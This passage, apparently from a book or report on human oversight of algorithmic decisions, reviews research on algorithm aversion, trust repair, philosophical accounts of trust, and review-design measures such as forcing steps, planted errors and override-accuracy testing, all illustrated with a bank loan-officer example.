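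The model was far from perfect, but betting on it would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error, and when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. Of the 741 people across the five experiments who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

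Watching the model make forecasts lowered people's confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while watching human forecasts lowered confidence in the human forecasts in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people tolerate errors from a person that they won't tolerate from an algorithm.

But some of the lost trust was undeserved. In the largest experiment, 1,036 participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

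| Forecaster | Estimate with no experience | Estimate after seeing both perform | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

With experience, people estimated both the model's performance and their own more accurately, and they still expected the model to get more states right than they would. But they acted on these beliefs poorly. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

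Reliance on an automated system depends on how much people trust their own judgment as well as how much they trust the system. Lee and See describe a study in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident in their own knowledge. Bank officers deciding whether to rely on a model or on their own judgment need to know how often they are wrong themselves, as well as how often the model is wrong.

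The effect also has limits. In the largest experiment, among people who expected the model to be perfect more often than they would be, 55% of those who had seen it perform still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. The difference is real, but most people in both groups bet on the model.

### A small power to adjust the output

In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. They told 288 people that the model predicted students' test results with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

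How much people could adjust a model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

The third experiment tested whether the effect would last once people had seen their results. Participants who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who had not, and thought more highly of the same model relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model without adjustment, compared with 12% of the others. Participants who chose to limit their adjustments to 10 percentiles were also more accurate in that round, with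 an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. The model alone had an average error of 18.2.

These results are encouraging for a manager who wants staff to use a good model, but they should concern anyone designing human control, because an adjustment of 2 percentiles cannot correct a serious mistake. An officer who could change the shop owner's oversized loan by only 2% would have no useful control over it, yet the experiments suggest that this power might make the officer considerably more willing to accept the model. Officers' satisfaction with their power to intervene is therefore poor evidence that they have enough of it.

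### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) noticed in *Algorithm appreciation* that the research on algorithm aversion fitted badly with daily life, in which people take advice from algorithms about routes, films, partners and investments. In their experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Lay people moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

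These findings contradict the experiments on aversion less than the papers' titles suggest. Participants in the appreciation experiments had not seen the algorithm fail, and most people in the aversion experiments also chose the model if they had no experience of it. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares separate experiments. Giving an algorithm's advice some weight is also a smaller commitment than letting it decide everything. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own differed from it by 8 percentiles on average, compared with almost 19 for those who did not see it.

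Trust also depends on the task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision didn't need to consider someone's individual circumstances. When either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a human. These findings suggest that a loan officer might readily accept a model's estimate of a bakery's default risk but resist its judgement of the owner's letter about the roadworks.

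The visibility of errors may be the most important of these differences for a reviewer. A bad loan can take months to fail, and officers usually don't hear from a wrongly refused applicant again. They therefore see few of the model's mistakes, which encourages the complacency that the control problem describes. One conspicuous failure could then turn them against the model, even if its reliability has not changed. The same office might go through both phases, so a survey of the officers' trust would give very different results depending on when the bank ran it.

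Professionals at work do not always fit either pattern. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were similarly accurate but put more than 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking. They then chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

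Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the officers treated the score as one consideration among many. That would be a good result, but the officers might instead have ignored the score, which would be disuse. The experiment compared one score with another, so it can't fully separate these explanations. The university used the score only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no applicant advanced or was eliminated because of it. An officer who has to accept or reject a specific recommendation is under more pressure to follow it.

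Other field research that Lee and colleagues review is equally mixed. In Virginia, risk scores influenced judges' sentences, but judges used the scores less over time. Child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These findings make it hard to treat algorithm aversion or appreciation as a fixed trait of people in general.

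### Repairing trust

An organisation that wants its staff to trust a system again after a visible failure can apologise, deny that the system was at fault, explain what happened, or simply let the system perform well. Much of the thinking about these methods comes from research on trust between people. In experiments that Peter Kim and colleagues published in 2004, participants judged a job applicant accused of an earlier violation. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial worked better when the accusation concerned integrity.

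In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, participants worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to do better. Denials were consistently the least effective, as one would expect given that people usually see a machine's mistake as a failure of competence. The other three had similar effects, but none of the four fully restored the participants' view of the robot as trustworthy after repeated mistakes.

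The timing of an apology also affects whether it repairs trust. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. Apologies and promises did not repair trust when they came immediately after the mistake, but did when they came as the person next had to decide whether to follow the robot. This suggests that a bank would repair trust more effectively with a notice beside the next relevant recommendation than with an email on the day of the failure.

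Explaining why an automated system makes errors can lead people to trust it too much. In three studies that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when neither was warranted.

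In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes the general danger as an explanation designed to win approval instead of to help people understand. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not these were correct, and proposes that the record of every important choice should state what would have changed that choice, so that others can test the claim. After the shop owner's loan, the officers could use the old file to test a statement such as "the system now stops any application whose stated turnover is more than twice the deposits in the bank statements", but they would have no way to check "we have improved the model".

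Renewed good performance restores trust more slowly, but it supplies evidence that an apology does not. Lee and See report that trust falls after a temporary fault and then gradually recovers. It may not recover completely, partly because people who have switched to manual control no longer see the system working. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until people understand it and learn to work around it. They may then rely on a system they know is faulty, which can be reasonable if they know where it fails.

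Restoring lost trust is undesirable when that trust was undeserved. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. Before the shop owner's loan, the bank's officers behaved as if it were right 99.9% of the time, and now they treat it as right 90% of the time. They trust it too little, but restoring their old confidence would bring back the overtrust that let the loan through. The bank should aim for trust that matches the model's 97% accuracy, and for less trust on the kinds of application the model handles badly. An effective apology would be harmful if the fault is still there. The bank also should not rush to reassure people, since in *Looks Fine to Me* the extra alertness that followed an agent's failure had already shrunk after one correct interaction.

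The bank should therefore check whether it has fixed the fault and remeasure the model's reliability before trying to change anyone's attitude. If the officers' distrust turns out to be excessive, the measurements are a better argument against it than an apology. If the distrust is justified, the bank needs to repair the model rather than try to raise the officers' trust.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

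The discussion so far has assumed that people can trust a machine, which many philosophers deny. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguished trust from mere reliance. To trust people, on her account, is to depend on their goodwill, which makes it possible for them to betray us. We can rely on people or things without depending on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, are supposed to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never taken on any responsibility for their clocks.

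A loan model has no goodwill, so by Baier's standard an officer can rely on it but can trust only the people who built it, chose it and maintain it. Interviews by Vereschak and colleagues suggest that many people already think this way. A designer who accepts the distinction should make sure that officers and applicants know who the people behind the model are and how to reach them. The designer should also avoid having the software apologise in the first person, since this invites people to expect goodwill from it.

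Baier also thought that trust could be morally bad. Her test was that a relationship of trust is suspect if it depends on something that would stop working once the other party knew about it. The test applies well to the power to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles. If a bank gave officers this power only because it makes people accept the model, the officers would probably accept the model less readily once they knew the reason. The bank would lose nothing by telling officers that it had given them a larger power because they sometimes know things the model does not.

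Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this kind of argument to AI, using three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting from the evidence that they will do what we need. The affective account adds that they act out of goodwill, and the normative account adds that they have an obligation for which we can hold them responsible. AI can satisfy the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes only reliance. AI can't satisfy the other two because it has no emotions and can't be held responsible. Ryan therefore objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which could shift responsibility away from the people who develop and use these systems.

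Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, though they add that it embodies those of its designers. The attitude they call trust affects whether people use a machine, even if philosophers would give it another name, so the dispute could be seen as one about a word. That view is enough to justify the psychological research, but it doesn't answer Ryan's worry about responsibility. A bank that calls its model trustworthy has not told anyone how often the model is wrong or who will answer for its mistakes. A designer persuaded by Ryan would drop the word and instead give a tested error rate for each kind of loan and the name of a person responsible for it.

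C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues instead that people can trust objects. In Nguyen's sense, to trust something is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. Climbers trust a rope this way when they climb without wondering whether it will hold, and many people trust their online calendars. Nguyen argues that we feel betrayed when such an object fails because we had made it part of how we think and act, and compares the feeling to being let down by our own memory. On this view, we have to trust many things because we lack the time and attention to question them all, though we can also be gullible about what we trust.

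Nguyen's account of trust comes very close to describing the control problem. In the psychologists' sense, an officer can trust a model and still check every file. On Nguyen's account, the officer does not trust the model until they stop checking. A bank should therefore want less trust, in this sense, wherever it depends on its reviewers to find mistakes.

Telling reviewers to question everything would not work either, because they need this kind of trust precisely because their attention is limited. A designer who follows Nguyen would instead decide which parts of a system people may safely stop questioning. Software that only adds up the figures in a bank statement is a good candidate, if it has passed the better-than-human threshold. For parts that have not passed it, the designer has to interrupt the officer's habit at the right moment, for example by holding a loan until the officer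 explains why the stated turnover differs from the deposits.

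## Designing the review so that reliance follows reliability

Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. They see its rating and click one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk reoffended. The 18% covers only the high-risk ratings, so these figures don't prove that the officials were careless, but the screen never required them to form their own view.

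A designer can change that sequence, what reviewers see beside a recommendation, what they are held accountable for, and how they keep up their skills. Some of these changes help only under narrow conditions, and a few can make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong output.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A cognitive forcing step interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people online. Participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a substitute. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after making their own decision,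 waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button to request it.

| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing steps more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed, so the steps probably reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another.

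Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the others. They trusted the AI in those systems slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it, but chance could explain both differences. The more participants trusted and liked a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A bank that picks the interface its officers like best may therefore pick the one with which they miss the most AI errors.

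The benefit also depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers (both the right ingredient and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Forcing steps may therefore be least helpful to the officers who are most inclined to approve the AI's recommendations without checking them.

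In a more recent study, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, the education researcher Dong Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups and analysed the answers of 218. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group decided before seeing the AI's advice, one saw the advice first, and one had no AI. Half of the advice was deliberately misleading.

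When the advice was misleading, 53.5% of final answers were right in the group that decided before seeing it, compared with 37.3% in the group that saw it first. The group that decided first did about as well as people without AI, and the other group did worse. When the advice was good, the two groups had similar results, at 65.2% and 66.2%.

These figures give a rough idea of when deciding first is worthwhile. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *g* the accuracy gained on those, and *l* the accuracy lost on the rest. Deciding first raises overall accuracy when

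*r* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

With a gain of 16.2 percentage points and a loss of 1 point, the threshold is about 6%. If a credit model were wrong 3% of the time, having officers decide first on every file would catch more of its mistakes but slightly lower overall accuracy. The estimate is very uncertain, because Yan's results are compatible with a loss of anywhere from zero to around 12 points. A 12-point loss would put the threshold above 40%. A bank might still accept some loss if the errors it caught were the most harmful. It makes sense to require a first decision on large loans, where a missed error could ruin the borrower, and to spare officers the work on small ones.

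### How a first decision can fail

People can make a correct judgment and then abandon it when an AI system disagrees. In the first of two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave its own rating, which contradicted the testimony in the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66.2% got it right. After this group saw the AI's wrong rating, with buttons to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right final answer. That was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the AI's rating first.

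Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up agreeing with the machine, while 67 compromised on "medium". A loan officer might do the same by halving the shop owner's oversized loan when the bank statements supported only a tenth of it. The log would record an override, but the owner would still have more debt than the shop could afford.

Yan's participants kept more of their advantage, perhaps because they had to choose a plan and a reason again after seeing the advice. The experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Still, a bank could easily keep the officer's first figure on the screen and ask the officer which document justifies any change to it.

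Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, by clinging to a bad first judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can strengthen a person's attachment to an initial mistake, or become a formality. Trainee teachers did revise their views. Good advice corrected a wrong first answer in 19.5% of cases, while misleading advice made a right one wrong in 10.3%. Formality is the more likely problem in an office where people review forty files a day, because an officer who knows that the model's answer is coming can type any plausible figure to see it. *Who Does What?* also cites research in which forcing steps made automation bias worse.

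### Explanations that a reviewer can check

An explanation is meant to show the reviewer where the system went wrong. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom study each explanation, because doing so takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. *Who Does What?* cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

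The form of the explanation matters a good deal. In the 2021 experiment Lumbroso cites, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. Lumbroso also describes a 2023 follow-up by Chen and colleagues, in which showing people how much each factor had counted produced the same bad result, but showing them similar cases improved their decisions. Kim and colleagues (2025), studying language models, also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People became better at telling them apart when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

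*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants that suggest explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone.

In the case of the shop owner's loan, a chart showing that high turnover contributed most to the model's recommendation would be accurate and would reassure the officer, because a shop with high turnover looks like a safe borrower. The officer would learn more from seeing the stated turnover of 1,200,000 beside the 120,000 that the shop had paid into its account that year. That comparison takes seconds and requires no understanding of the model. However, it works only for errors that show up in the documents, and somebody has to link each figure to its source.

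A bank can also show the evidence and withhold the recommendation. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, earlier work found that people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations of this kind. Like the forcing steps, this approach has the drawback of requiring the most effort from people who may not want to think hard.

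### Showing how confident the system is

An officer could use a confidence figure on each file to decide which files to check more carefully, for example those of the seasonal shops on which a model does worse. This works only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the recommendations marked "80%" are right. Many systems produce numbers that look like probabilities of being right but are not. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* points out that a language model's likelihood for the next piece of text is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct.

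Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of their system that displayed its confidence whenever it was uncertain. People who saw this did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestion and its explanation. One experiment on meals can't rule out a benefit, but it gives a bank little reason to expect much from showing a confidence percentage. Showing one could also make the model's confident mistakes more persuasive.

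Even when a score is well calibrated, an equally good model might have scored the same person quite differently. This uncertainty can be large, as the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues shows. Its two models used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of applicants and the other on two. For about a fifth of all applicants, the two models' rankings differed by at least 30 percentile points. Officers saw only one score, with no indication that another model disagreed.

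The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. About 4.4% of them got in when officers saw the higher score and about 4.0% when officers saw the lower one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The data rule out an average effect of much more than one percentage point. But because only about 4% of applicants get in, a one-point effect would change an applicant's chance by about a quarter, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that matters to applicants.

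Nobody in this experiment saw a confidence figure, so it can't show whether such figures help. But it shows that an arbitrary choice between models need not have a large effect on decisions, even if reviewers know nothing about the uncertainty. This may be because the score served as a rough guide, with no cut-off, but Lee and colleagues did not vary its role. A lender could use the same method, running two equally accurate models and sending an officer the files on which they disagree most. This would expose some errors that neither model's own confidence would reveal, but it would miss the extra zero, which would distort both models' scores.

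### Answering for accuracy

People who expect to defend a decision have a reason to look beyond the recommendation. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey cautioned that these results were not conclusive. Zerilli and colleagues add that it remains unclear whether accountability also reduces complacency and how the threat of audits affects job satisfaction.

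As with written reasons for overrides, accountability has to cover both accepted and rejected recommendations, and the bank should judge them by the same standard.

Repayment is a poor standard because it takes months to observe, depends partly on luck and is unknown for refused applicants. A better standard is whether the documents in the file supported the decision at the time. By that standard, the officer who approved the shop owner's loan made a mistake even if the loan was repaid, and an officer who refused a loan for a good reason decided correctly even if the applicant later prospered elsewhere.

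Audits take up the time of someone qualified to re-examine the files. If officers lack the time or information to do better, audits only make them easier to blame.

### Planting errors

An organisation can also plant errors in the system's output so that its reviewers have something to find. Zerilli and colleagues call these "catch trials" and consider them promising, but say their effectiveness needs more research. Mitchell and colleagues, who call them "canaries", suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer.

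Zerilli and colleagues point out that planted errors covertly make a dependable system less reliable, without curing complacency. They rely on people's tendency to watch unreliable systems more closely. Suppose a model is wrong on 0.5% of files and a bank officer reviews forty a day. The officer will meet a real error about once a week. If the bank adds one faulty file a day, the officer will meet about six errors a week, or one in about 3% of files. The model serves real applicants as well as before, but the officer now has more reason to check the files carefully.

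Planting faulty files conflicts with calibrated trust. If officers believe that all the errors are the model's own, they will think it six times less reliable than it is and may start overruling good recommendations. The bank can avoid most of this by telling officers the model's true error rate and that some files contain planted errors, without saying which. Officers can then trust the model as much as its true error rate warrants and still have a reason to check each file. Planting files openly also passes Baier's test, because the practice still works once officers know about it.

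The effect may be as short-lived as the extra alertness in *Looks Fine to Me*. Officers may also learn what planted errors look like and search for misplaced zeros while missing an implausible business plan. A bank should therefore vary the type and timing of the planted errors.

Planting errors in live cases raises an ethical problem, because a real applicant could suffer if the officer missed one. Lee and colleagues faced a similar problem. They considered it impermissible to show admissions officers scores they knew to be worse for some applicants, so they chose at random between two models they could defend equally well. A deliberately false loan recommendation cannot be defended in that way, and the applicant neither benefits from the exercise nor has agreed to it.

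The safest course is for the bank to plant invented applications or altered copies of closed files, and to stop any resulting decision before it releases money or sends a letter. An invented borrower can't attend an interview, so the method suits document review better than interviews. The bank must also keep planted files out of the model's training data.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may start to focus on whatever is measured. If an organisation plants errors to keep reviewers alert, it should not punish someone for missing a single one. It can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors reviewers catch, but that needs a more careful design.

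### Regular practice without the model

None of these measures will help an officer who no longer knows how to assess a loan. For process plants, Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who oversee AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They base this on research on skill loss and do not test how much practice is enough.

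Practicing without the model on live applications leads to more wrong decisions if officers are less accurate alone than with it. Suppose an officer gets 4% of files wrong alone and 2.4% wrong with the model. If the officer handles 20 files a week alone, the bank should expect about one additional wrong decision every three weeks. That may be acceptable for small loans if the bank can easily correct the mistakes.

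Old applications avoid this harm and also give officers faster feedback. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback, and a live loan may take a year to provide that feedback. With a closed loan, the officer can learn the same afternoon whether the borrower repaid. The bank can't provide that feedback for applicants it refused, so practice on old files may teach officers more about bad approvals than about bad refusals. Officers also can't interview the applicants in old files.

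Officers who decide before seeing the model's answer get some practice during ordinary work, provided they take that first decision seriously. The practice is weaker than working alone, because they know they are about to see an answer.

### Making the work bearable

Most of the experiments above lasted less than an hour, but reviewers do the job for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to read and comment on at least five of its conversations a week. The tutors found this repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

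In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors particularly valued the filter, which let them choose more stimulating conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. In questionnaires, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery than before the changes.

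Tutors still doubted that their work mattered. The assistant's behaviour had changed only once in response to their comments. They also had no agreed standard for judging it, and one tutor noticed having treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but that someone in charge must set it.

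The study had eight tutors, who used the new interface for about three weeks, so it can't establish how large the improvements were. It also measured the quality of the work rather than the number of errors caught, and improving one can worsen the other. If loan officers could filter for interesting files, nobody might open the shop owner's application, because it looks routine. A bank could let officers choose the order of their files but not skip any. It should also tell them what happened after they disagreed with the model, and whether anyone fixed the fault they had found.

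The table below lists the failure that each measure mainly addresses. "Laboratory only" includes online experiments and invented scenarios.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or asking for the recommendation | Automation bias | **Laboratory only**, with mixed results |
| Explanations linked to checkable evidence | Automation bias | **Laboratory only** |
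| Displayed confidence | Trusting every output equally | **Laboratory only**, with no clear benefit |
| A rough score without a cut-off | Depending on one model's arbitrary score | Field experiment at one university, which did not test the format itself |
| Accountability for accuracy | Automation bias, possibly complacency | **Laboratory only** |
| Planted errors | Complacency | Argument from **laboratory** findings on reliability |
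| Regular unaided practice | Loss of skill | Argument from skill loss in other work |
| Filters, feedback and contact with colleagues | Boredom and loss of motivation | Field study of eight tutors, which did not measure errors caught |

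## Testing whether human review works

An organisation that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert can also count how many the reviewers find. Most organisations have the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, which is easier to collect. It was under 1% in the Polish job centres and 3.2% among the Catalan prison officials. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites European and British regulatory guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if the human agrees with the system too often.

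### What the override rate leaves out

Suppose a model recommends whether to accept or refuse 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 of them wrong. Loan officers override 40 of the recommendations, correcting a mistake in 15 cases and rejecting a correct recommendation in 25. The model alone would have got 950 applications right, while the model and officers together get 940 right.

The override rate here is 4%, but it would also be 4% for a team that did much better or much worse:

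| Right overrides, out of 40 | Correct decisions, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 990 |
| 20 | 950 |
| 15 | 940 |
| 2 (the average if officers picked files blindly) | 914 |
| 0 | 910 |

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the range for any yes-or-no decision. If a system is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its recommendations, the final decisions can be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate. Their definitions also show what makes the difference:

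final accuracy = right acceptances + right overrides

system's accuracy = right acceptances + wrong overrides

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves right overrides minus wrong overrides, which is why a team beats the system only if more than half of its overrides are right. In the example, 15 of the 40 overrides (37.5%) are right and 25 are wrong, so the team gets ten fewer decisions right than the system.

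These officers have some skill. Only 5% of the model's recommendations are wrong, so random overrides would be right 5% of the time, while theirs are right 37.5% of the time. They still make the results worse, because most of their overrides are wrong. The model makes only 50 mistakes, so officers who override more than 100 recommendations will do worse than the model, however skilled they are. A regulator that insists on frequent disagreement could force a bank with an accurate model to make more mistakes.

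When one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the threshold also depends on the direction of the override. If a bad loan does four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, officers who turn refusals into approvals must be right more than 80% of the time to reduce total harm, while those who turn approvals into refusals need to be right only more than 20% of the time. The 40 overrides, 15 of them correct, would prevent 60 units of harm and cause 25 if they all blocked loans, but would prevent 15 and cause 100 if they all granted loans. A bank should therefore calculate override accuracy separately for each direction.

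Override accuracy doesn't count the algorithm's mistakes that officers leave alone, so an officer who overrides once a year and is right has a perfect score. The bank also needs to measure the share of errors that officers catch, which in the example is 15 out of 50, or 30%. A rise in the team's accuracy doesn't prove that review has improved. If the bank persuaded its officers never to override, the team would go from 940 correct decisions to 950, but the officers would catch no errors.

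### Switching and holding out

These figures describe the team's results without showing how the system's advice affected the reviewer. An officer who accepts a right recommendation may have learned from it, or may have reached the same answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by having people decide, see the advice, and decide again. They then calculate two shares:

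relative AI reliance = switches to the system's right answer ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the system was right

relative self-reliance = right answers the person kept ÷ cases where the person began right and the system was wrong

Suppose an officer and a model disagree on 30 files. The model is right on 20 of them, and the officer switches to its answer on 15, so relative AI reliance is 75%. The officer's initial answer is right on the other ten, but the officer keeps that answer on only four, so relative self-reliance is 40%. With the model's help, the officer gets 19 of the 30 files right, compared with ten for the officer alone and 20 for the model alone.

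Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and rejected wrong advice in 71.9%. When the system highlighted the words that had influenced it, the rate of switching to correct advice rose to 38.9%, while the rate of rejecting wrong advice barely changed. The two groups rated their trust in the AI almost the same, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference.

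One measure can improve while the other worsens. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included similar examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation. A combined score can also rise without progress on the errors that worry a bank most. In the two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

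Both measures leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the system's. If the officer in the shop owner's case had glanced at the inflated turnover and decided to approve before seeing the model's output, that loan would count in neither. The measures also require people to decide before they see the system's answer, which is itself a cognitive forcing step. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this two-step design and 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers. If a bank's officers normally see the recommendation at once, such a test will probably overstate how well they review recommendations. The two measures are useful for diagnosing a problem, but the main test should follow the office's normal procedure.

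### A test that a bank could run

The bank needs to compare officers alone, the model alone, and officers with the model. In *Man and Machine*, their review of AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make a similar distinction and point out that a tool can predict better than judges without improving their decisions when they use it as advice. Suppose the officers alone would have got 900 of the 1,000 applications right. The team's 940 is then clearly better than the officers' result and slightly worse than the model's. If the bank compared the team only with its officers, it would conclude that review was working.

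To run the test, the bank could take 2,400 closed applications and ask experienced assessors, who do not see the model's output, whether the documents in each file support approval. Officers would then assess a random half of the files alone and the other half with the model, under their usual quota, and nobody would see the same file twice. The bank would also record the model's decision on every file.

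The bank makes sure that 60 of the 1,200 files officers assess with the model carry a wrong recommendation. It should use mistakes the model has actually made, so that they are as varied and as hard to spot as the ones officers normally face. Four officers who each review 40 files a day would need seven and a half days for this half of the test. Spreading the files over several months of ordinary work would be better, because people behave differently during a week when they know they are being tested.

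If the officers catch 18 of the 60 errors, the bank's estimate is 30%, give or take about 12 percentage points. This is the usual 95% margin:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.12

The true share could therefore be from about 18% to 42%. Halving the margin would take four times as many wrong cases. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives, because 60 files seen by four people provide less information than 60 files seen by 60 people. Override accuracy is also uncertain. In the earlier example, 15 of 40 overrides were right, with a margin of about 15 points, so the bank could not yet rule out that slightly more than half of its officers' overrides are right in the long run.

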